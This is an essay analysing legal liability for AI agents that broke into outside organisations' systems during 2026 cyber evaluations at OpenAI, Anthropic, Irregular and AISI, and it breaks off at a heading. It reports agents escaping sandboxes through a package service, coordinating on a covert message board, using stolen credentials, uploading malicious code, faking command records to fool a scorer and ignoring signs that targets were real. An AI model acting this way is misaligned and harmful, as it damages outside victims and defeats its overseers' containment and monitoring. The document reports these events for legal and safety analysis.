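# Liability when AI agents reach other organisations' systems, in testing and in use

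## AI agents, test environments and the parties who may be liable

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing inside its own research network got out onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions that "no human directed".

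Intrusions like this cost money even when the intruder steals little. The clean-up described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) included rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials, hiring outside forensic specialists and reporting to law enforcement. A human intruder would be the obvious one to pay. When software breaks in while pursuing a goal that somebody else set, the cost may fall on the company that trained the model, the firm that ran the test or a business that put the model to work, or it may stay with the victim.

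### Agents, sandboxes and tests

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A chatbot, by contrast, gives an answer and leaves a person to act on it. Agents are not hard to build. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains that people can take a large language model, give it access to tools such as web search and write it a set of instructions. Because the agent chooses how to reach the goal it is given, a harmless request can lead to it breaking into a computer system.

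A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other networks. OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. When a model tries to run a program or edit a file, the sandbox carries out the action and limits what the model can access. Sandboxes can still have openings, though. OpenAI's agents needed to install software packages, so the company let them reach one internal service that fetched packages from the internet, and the agents got out through that service.

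Some sandboxes also protect only the organisation running the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security test in which virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems but let them reach the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents targeted outside parties on the internet, and none tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute.

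Both organisations were running a cyber evaluation, a test that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that in such an exercise the tester gives the model a fictional scenario, hides a piece of secret information (the "flag") on another machine in the network, and tells the model to break in and fetch it. The tester doesn't prescribe a method. Some exercises take place on a cyber range, a simulated network that mimics real systems.

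Designers make test environments realistic to find out what a model could do to a real target. As a result, an agent instructed to attack may come across a real company and mistake it for part of the test. Anthropic emphasises this risk in explaining its own incidents, but such confusion does not fully explain them, since in some runs its model worked out that the target was real and carried on.

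Before releasing a model, a developer adds production safeguards, including monitoring and filters such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous activity. Developers and evaluators often switch these safeguards off for cyber evaluations. With the filters on, an attack might fail because the model lacks the skill or only because a filter stopped it, and a developer has to know which to decide how much protection the model needs. OpenAI (2026), in its first account of the Hugging Face intrusion, said it left the classifiers off to estimate the model's maximal capability. AISI does the same and calls the configuration common practice.

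A model without filters may still have been trained to avoid harmful acts. In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic's models kept their safety training, while OpenAI's ran with reduced refusals on cyber tasks. Both developers depended heavily on containment. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did, and that testing without them is safe only inside an appropriately contained environment. A claimant's lawyer could use that statement because the developer, though it had a good scientific reason to remove the filters, chose to rely on containment.

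### Escape, open path and overreach

How an agent reached an outsider's system matters to almost every question of fault. The incidents of 2026 fall into three groups, called here "escape", "open path" and "overreach".

An escape occurs when an agent gets past an existing barrier. OpenAI's test environment, for example, gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a flaw in the package service that its maker did not know about (a "zero-day") and used it to reach the internet.

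An open path is one where a barrier that everyone assumed was there is missing. Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several developers, ran capture-the-flag exercises that were meant to have no internet connection. The models were told they were offline, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real website, and a model attacked the real site. OpenAI (2026), reporting on its own models in Irregular's tests, notes that the attack involved no sophisticated escape and apparently only a basic security weakness in the site.

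In cases of overreach, somebody gives the agent access, and the agent uses it for more than the task allows. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not specify how they could use the internet. Agents opened accounts with outside services, and one tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

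Overreach is also the most likely of the three in everyday use, because an agent needs access to be useful. In Australia, a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. PBS reported that it removed someone from the waiting list and booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed.

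After an escape, the parties will argue about whether the containment was good enough and whether anyone could have expected a model to find a hole that nobody knew of. An open path leaves less room for that argument, because a check of the network before the test could have found the fault whatever the model's abilities. The remaining question is who was responsible for the check, and the companies' accounts already differ in tone. OpenAI describes a misconfiguration in the testing environment, while Anthropic uses that word but also writes of a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. Anthropic adds that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in the spirit of the blameless reviews that engineers hold after a failure. A court hearing a claim between Anthropic and Irregular would have to decide who was at fault.

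In a case of overreach, the parties argue about what the agent's instructions permitted and how clearly. They may also dispute whether the agent overreached or escaped. OpenAI gave its agents access to the package service, and a claimant might say that the agents misused access the company had left open to them. OpenAI would answer that the service gave access only to software packages until the agents broke that restriction.

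### The chain of parties

Suppose a developer, a company that trains AI models, sends a new model before release to an evaluator, an outside firm or public institute that builds or runs tests of models. After release, a travel company becomes the deployer by building a booking agent on the model and offering it to the public. A customer, the user, asks the agent for a room in a full hotel. The agent opens false accounts on a booking platform, against the platform's terms, and uses them to get into the hotel's reservation system, where it cancels a stranger's booking and copies the guest list. The hotel is the affected organisation, an outsider whose systems or data the agent reached without permission. The hotel's guests are last in the chain, and they may well turn to the hotel first, since it is the only one of these companies they have dealt with.

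When an agent reaches another organisation's systems during a test, there is no separate deployer or user, and the developer or the evaluator sets the task. The outside parties affected are much the same as when an agent is in ordinary use. AISI's agents acted through GitHub, a platform where programmers publish and review code, and GitHub confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems, it was still working out whether the agents involved had reached partner or customer data.

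Lists of possible defendants vary. Axios divides responsibility among the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* gives a longer list, adopted in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues statements on English law and new technology. It covers data providers, developers of general-purpose models, developers of applications, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Neither list names evaluators separately, although the agents in the Irregular and AISI cases started in evaluators' environments.

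One company can hold several of these roles at once, as OpenAI did when it tested its own models. With openly downloadable models, different parties hold the roles. Axios points out that if a business builds an agent on such a model and runs it in someone else's cloud, it is hard to say who should pay.

The affected organisation may not know whom to ask. Hugging Face could not at first tell which model had attacked it. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

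### The legal vocabulary

An intrusion can lead to a criminal case, a civil case or both. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the injured party sues and usually must show only that its account is more likely true than not. It can ask for damages, money to make up for a loss, or for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. The hotel in the example would want damages for its clean-up and perhaps an injunction ordering the travel company to delete the guest list. Regulators in some fields can also impose fines, but these do not normally compensate the victim.

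Civil liability comes mainly from duties that parties take on voluntarily, chiefly by contract, and duties that the law imposes, chiefly through tort (the law of civil wrongs). Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that contract will generally decide who bears a loss within the AI supply chain. Often the affected organisation is not a party to those contracts, has no contract with the evaluator and did not agree to the test, so it has to rely on tort or on a statute.

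Many laws also require a state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, before anyone is liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised computer access, repeatedly refers to conduct done "knowingly" or "intentionally". In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention will be hard to attribute to the company. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* says that the law recognises no state of mind in AI, so the conduct of the organisation behind it may matter more.

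Recklessness is a lower bar than intent, though people disagree about how much lower. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* he describes a reckless company as one that was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead. That is a demanding definition, because American criminal law more often treats recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial risk, and near-certainty as a form of knowledge.

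Civil claims often depend on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, gave the Los Angeles Times the comparison of a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage. The owner intended no harm but knew what a tiger could do. Under ordinary negligence law, the missing lock would matter a great deal. The comparison may be harsher than Nelson intends, though, because common-law courts have traditionally held owners of wild animals strictly liable, which means they were liable without any carelessness, even if the cage had a good lock. Whether strict liability should apply to AI is still disputed.

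What counts as foreseeable changes as incidents accumulate. Calo thinks OpenAI could argue that there was no precedent, but that later companies could not. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory dated 30 July, already described the risk as foreseeable legal exposure. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A court might therefore treat an escape in June 2026 differently from an identical one that October.

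Nobody can sue an AI agent. Courts give judgment against legal persons, meaning human beings or entities, such as companies, that can own property and answer a lawsuit. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026) describes the legal system as assuming that whoever does harm is responsive to a court, which an AI agent might not be. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK taskforce starts from the same premise, reasoning that AI systems have no legal personality and so responsibility must lie elsewhere. Some American states have written this into statute. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, in a list that also includes plants, weather and bodies of water. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports earlier laws in Idaho and North Dakota.

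Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer often has to answer for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted by eNCA, argues that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. In the UK taskforce's reading of English law, however, vicarious liability does not apply to an AI agent's actions, because there is no person whose wrong the company could answer for. The company can still be liable for its own carelessness or for an employee's wrongful use of AI, but the claimant has to identify a human decision to complain about, such as switching off the filters or leaving a connection unchecked.

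### Legal, contractual and reputational exposure

Legal exposure is the risk that a court or regulator will order a party to pay, order it to change what it does, or punish it. Contractual exposure is the risk that a party has broken a contract or must cover somebody else's loss because it agreed to. This can shift costs from one company to another before a case reaches court. Reputational exposure is the risk that a party will lose business because customers, investors or officials trust it less, whether or not it broke a rule.

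These losses can occur separately. Soon after the disclosures, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that the company would not take legal action for the time being. This temporarily removed the most obvious claimant. But his statement did not bind prosecutors or Hugging Face's own customers, and OpenAI's customers could still reconsider what they let its agents access.

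## The 2026 incidents: what the agents did, who knew, and who was harmed

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. A court would check their accounts against logs, internal messages and sworn testimony. The accounts are still useful because the companies admit several things in them that a claimant would otherwise have to prove.

### The warnings at OpenAI, May to July

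OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. They escaped through the package service, which runs on JFrog's Artifactory software. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single login to that service. Some tasks also included a web cache, which let agents read internet pages under central controls.

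The trouble started in training, weeks before the test, when an agent was given a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and within a day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents wrote their notes with the login OpenAI had given them, so they did not need to hack anything to build it.

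By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Other agents went out through the web cache, picked up Hugging Face access tokens that were already public, and used them to create a repository on the platform and set up a relay there for their own traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July intrusion. Around the same time, one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.

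So more than six weeks before the attack, somebody at OpenAI had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet, neither of which the company had intended. In discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side has to hand over documents, a claimant would try to find out whether senior managers had been told.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week, until the volume of their activity crashed it late on 4 July.

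On 5 July responders found the administrator-level compromise, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt version online early the next day, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the weak points they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were back on the public internet.

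The restart is probably the hardest decision for OpenAI to defend. Before 5 July it could argue that its staff had misread an ambiguous alert. By 7 July it knew that agents taking this test had seized a central service and held it for days, yet it ran more cyber tests in which agents could still reach a rebuilt copy of that service. OpenAI's best answer is that it had fixed the flaw it knew of and the agents then found a different, unknown one. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. That may help on intent, but it helps less on carelessness, since the responders on 27 June had already described the board.

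The rebuild also left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained its internal research model during the weeks when the message board and unintended internet access were available. On 8 July, agents running that model found a new way to pass notes through the rebuilt service and had a message board working again within hours.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its own secrets, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on the company's production systems, which serve its customers. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrative control in several clusters of machines.

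By the time the incident ended on 13 July, agents had run code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle datasets for users) and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. On the last day they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's source code, which never went live.

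The incidents also affected people and businesses other than Hugging Face. Agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and copied private data into public repositories on the platform. They took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a launch point. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not breached. Agents also stored stolen credentials and attack files in somebody's account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". Each of these people or businesses could have a small claim, and they may be harder to satisfy than one large partner with an interest in staying on good terms. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

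Two models took part, but most of the activity came from the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, ran in the same tests without its usual safeguards. One of Sol's agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI therefore can't attribute the whole episode to an experimental model that customers will never use.

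Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to more agents, which were by then breaking into its own research infrastructure. It began shutting ExploitGym down that afternoon. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement to Hugging Face that day and to the public on 21 July.

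OpenAI gave notice quickly once it understood what had happened, but its detection was weak. Its monitoring missed the attack on outside systems during the three days it lasted and for six days afterwards, and the alert that finally worked was about an attack on OpenAI itself.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This monitoring checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI already had such a system but used it mainly for internal coding work. A claimant would argue that the company had an effective precaution and failed to use it. However, OpenAI made its estimate with hindsight, when it knew what to look for. American evidence rules also generally bar claimants from using later improvements to prove negligence, though claimants can use them to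 show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this.

### OpenAI's explanation and the outside review

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assigned goal. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22% of ExploitGym's tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's makers had warned that some tasks might be impossible.

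The training record casts doubt on the word "rare". OpenAI found that the research model increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools as training went on, and was sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI made this finding after the attack, so it doesn't prove that anyone knew beforehand, but it suggests that a review of the same records in June would have revealed the behaviour.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90%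 quickly took part. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

The reviewers and OpenAI disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers. The harm to Hugging Face is the same either way, but the motive could affect whether the attack was foreseeable, because a developer that expects models to look up answers might guard the answers and still miss an attack like this one.

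Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI also differ on how reliable the records are. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had faked part of the record of which commands they ran. The fakes they found were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and lawyers would have reason to try, because the transcripts are the best evidence of what the agents did.

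The review does not settle whether OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI set the review's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July only.) The reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's investigation, and their brief did not cover the May events in training.

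The reviewers spent six days on the premises and took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting reviewers in affected some judgment calls in the drafting. Their findings on agent behaviour are still useful evidence because they read more than a thousand transcripts, though with a lot of help from AI that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's own account is still the only public evidence on what staff knew and what they should have done about it. CrowdStrike, a security firm, also checked key findings, but it did so to assist OpenAI's lawyers, which can sometimes keep a firm's working papers from the other side.

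### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet and found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

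Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the models were online, and the prompt did not say which systems the models could attack. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

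Anthropic did not miss an alarm as OpenAI did on 27 June. A claimant would point instead to April, when Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It began a company-wide effort to harden its security and moved about 150 product engineers onto that and related work, but the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic could reply that it was doing more than most companies. However, it had recognised the danger in general terms and still left out the part of its work with the fewest safeguards.

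The models reacted very differently to signs that their targets were real, and a court would probably look at each in turn.

**Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic's July account mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its longer assessment, published on 9 September, describes more serious conduct in the most aggressive run, where the model downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded.

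The model seems to have assumed that the attack was authorised because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model touched the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice to the system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The original prompt did not include such a note, though it would have taken only one sentence.

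**Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry most programmers use to install Python software. To open an account there, it first looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. The package ran on 15 real systems and stayed up for about an hour, until PyPI's own security systems removed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

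Early on, the model reasoned that if the internet were real, uploading the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic reported that it had shown the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack the model had drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. In replays with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model described its situation differently but did not clearly act differently. It gave up the PyPI upload only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.

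**An internal research model** lost its assigned target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems and cloud accounts. Then it saw the company's name, concluded that the company was real, and stopped. In July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign, but when it later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. A defendant could still point out that the model stopped, but could not argue that it could be expected to.

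An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the fourth incident, in January. Anthropic missed the transcripts in its first search and found them in August while gathering material for METR. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped it from quitting, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it took administrator control of an outsider's machine, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. It considered only briefly that the machine might belong to someone outside the exercise, and it continued until its computing budget ran out.

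The September count is therefore seven runs in four incidents. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Irregular built all four evaluations. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, and said Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. By September Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.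 It had seen milder forms of both in earlier models and published those findings before the incidents came to light.

If the only problem was an open connection, much of the blame could fall on whoever should have checked it, which may have been Irregular. If the model was disposed to carry on regardless, more of the blame falls on Anthropic, which trained the model and had described this tendency in print. Anthropic used "recklessness" to describe the model, not to admit that anyone at the company was reckless, though a jury might struggle to separate the two.

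Anthropic's tests of newer models are relevant to whether later defendants can claim they did not foresee harmful actions by agents. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. Anthropic has promised it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and access to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR had published no findings from the investigation by 5 November, when it released a report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own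 development?* notes that the two projects are separate. Until METR reports its findings, Anthropic's account of what its own staff and Irregular's staff knew has no outside check. METR (2026) also reported on 31 August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### The UK institute's test and other cases

In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 was again running without its cyber safeguards, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to the open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. The institute reports in a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that no harm resulted.

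AISI also replayed the scenario after telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful. This is worse for a defendant than anything in Anthropic's replays, where a clear enough statement changed the models' behaviour. An evaluator that leaves internet access on can't assume that telling the model a target is real will be enough protection.

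Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the episode until Reuters made it public, according to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face intrusion is therefore weaker evidence of its general practice than it first appeared, especially as Hugging Face had announced that intrusion before OpenAI knew of it.

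### The incidents by route

The table sorts the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI by how the agents reached outsiders. OpenAI appears twice because it had allowed one of its agents onto the web in May but not in July. The figures for runs and damage come from the developers' own reports. Where Anthropic's July and September figures differ, the table uses September's.

| Route | Incident | What stood between the agent and outsiders | Harm to outsiders | When outsiders learned of it |
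|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | OpenAI, ExploitGym, July | No direct internet access; agents got out through unknown flaws in the package service | Code run on 41 Hugging Face production workers; four private repositories taken; smaller intrusions elsewhere | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI told it of the link on 20 July |
| Open path | Anthropic and Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Nothing but a mistaken statement that there was no internet | User records copied, at least one account deleted | Notice sent 27 July |
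| Open path | Anthropic and Irregular, Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Malicious package run on 15 systems; one security company's database entered | Notice sent 27 July |
| Open path | Anthropic and Irregular, internal research model | The same | One company's systems and cloud accounts entered | Notice sent 27 July |
| Open path | Anthropic and Irregular, early Claude Opus 4.6, January | The same, and the agent could not quit the task | Administrator control of one machine; one person's information read | After Anthropic found the run in August; public on 9 September |
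| Overreach | OpenAI, training run, 13 May | OpenAI allowed web access; the agent used a stranger's exposed token | None reported | Public on 26 August |
| Overreach | AISI, Claude Mythos 5, July | Internet deliberately on; no rules on how to use it | None, according to AISI | Public on 4 August |

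## Computer-intrusion laws when no person ordered the intrusion

If a person had done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would have a fairly easy case. Alston & Bird write that a human who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would certainly commit a crime under the CFAA. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya takes the same view of the stolen credentials and the data taken from production systems in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how its case differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab.

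The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to people and companies that mean to enter a computer without permission, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI meant an agent to enter Hugging Face's systems. Civil claims face the same problem, because a victim who sues under the CFAA has to prove that the defendant violated it.

### The elements of the CFAA

Four provisions of 18 U.S.C. § 1030 could apply to an intrusion by an agent. They differ mainly in the mental state they require.

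| Provision | Conduct | Mental element for getting in | Mental element for damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information | Intent | No damage needed | One year; five in some cases, such as when the information is worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowledge of the transmission; no access needed | Intent | Ten years if serious harm follows, otherwise one; up to 20 years if the offender attempts to cause, or knowingly or recklessly causes, serious bodily injury, and up to life if death |
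| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intent | Recklessness | Five years if serious harm follows; otherwise one |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent | None | One year |

"Serious harm" is shorthand for the harms listed in the statute, including losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health and damage to ten or more computers.

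Some elements will rarely be in dispute. A "person" can be a company. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad, so nearly every machine on the internet qualifies.

Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so a pure data theft may cause no damage in this sense. Loss is much broader and covers any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring systems. It clearly includes Hugging Face's costs for forensic specialists and rebuilding machines.

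Authorisation is harder to assess. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared it to a gate that is either up or down. A person who may open a file does not break the law by opening it for a bad reason, but a person who gets into files that are off limits does. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting data open to the public is not access without authorisation. Hugging Face's production servers were not open to the public, and the agents used stolen credentials on them.

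Shared passwords are a harder case, and agents will often use them. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, applies a test he first proposed in 2016. If an account holder gives someone else the password, that person is authorised only while acting on the account holder's behalf, as an agent in the ordinary legal sense. Kerr compares this to an owner lending an employee a house key to feed the pets, where the permission extends only as far as the owner intended. He was writing in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, about customers who let software into their own accounts. His test would not authorise an agent to use a stranger's password that it found in a public dataset, because the agent would not be acting on the stranger's behalf.

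### The recklessness theory

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, makes the best-known case against the developers. It suggests that a prosecutor or claimant could use the recklessness standard in (a)(5)(B), arguing that a company recklessly disregards a known risk when it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet.

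Under (a)(5)(B), the defendant must have entered the computer intentionally and caused the damage recklessly, so conduct that many people would call reckless is not enough without intentional entry. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, lists intentional access without authorisation as the first thing the government must prove, before recklessness.

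Subsection (a)(5)(B) covers a hacker who intentionally breaks into a hospital network to look around and, careless of the consequences, accidentally crashes a server. OpenAI may have been careless about whether its agents would get into anything at all, which (a)(5)(B) doesn't cover. Neither does (a)(5)(C), which also requires intentional access, though it has no mental element for damage.

The drafting history also favours the developers. In 1986 Congress changed the mental element in (a)(2) from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee said it wanted to cover deliberate intrusions but not mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones.

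A prosecutor has a few ways to argue around this. One is that the testers intended a break-in, since they told the model to attack. But they told it to attack machines that they owned or had permission to use, which is lawful. Criminal law sometimes transfers a guilty intention from one victim to another, as when someone shoots at one person and hits a second, but a person who aims at a target on a shooting range has no guilty intention to transfer.

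A better argument is that a court might find intent if staff were practically certain that agents would enter outsiders' systems and ran the test anyway. This is particularly so in a civil case, because tort law has long treated such certainty as intent. OpenAI's own account does not show that staff were this certain. The warnings of 27 June and 5 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and suggested only that agents might get out. Ignoring such a warning is usually carelessness or recklessness rather than intent.

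The strongest evidence would be proof that an employee knew agents were inside somebody else's system and let them continue, because the company could no longer call the access an accident after that point. An internal OpenAI team noticed unapproved internet access around May. Whether that team also knew that agents were using exposed Hugging Face tokens could matter more to a CFAA case than anything OpenAI's responders did in July.

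### Morris and Bowen

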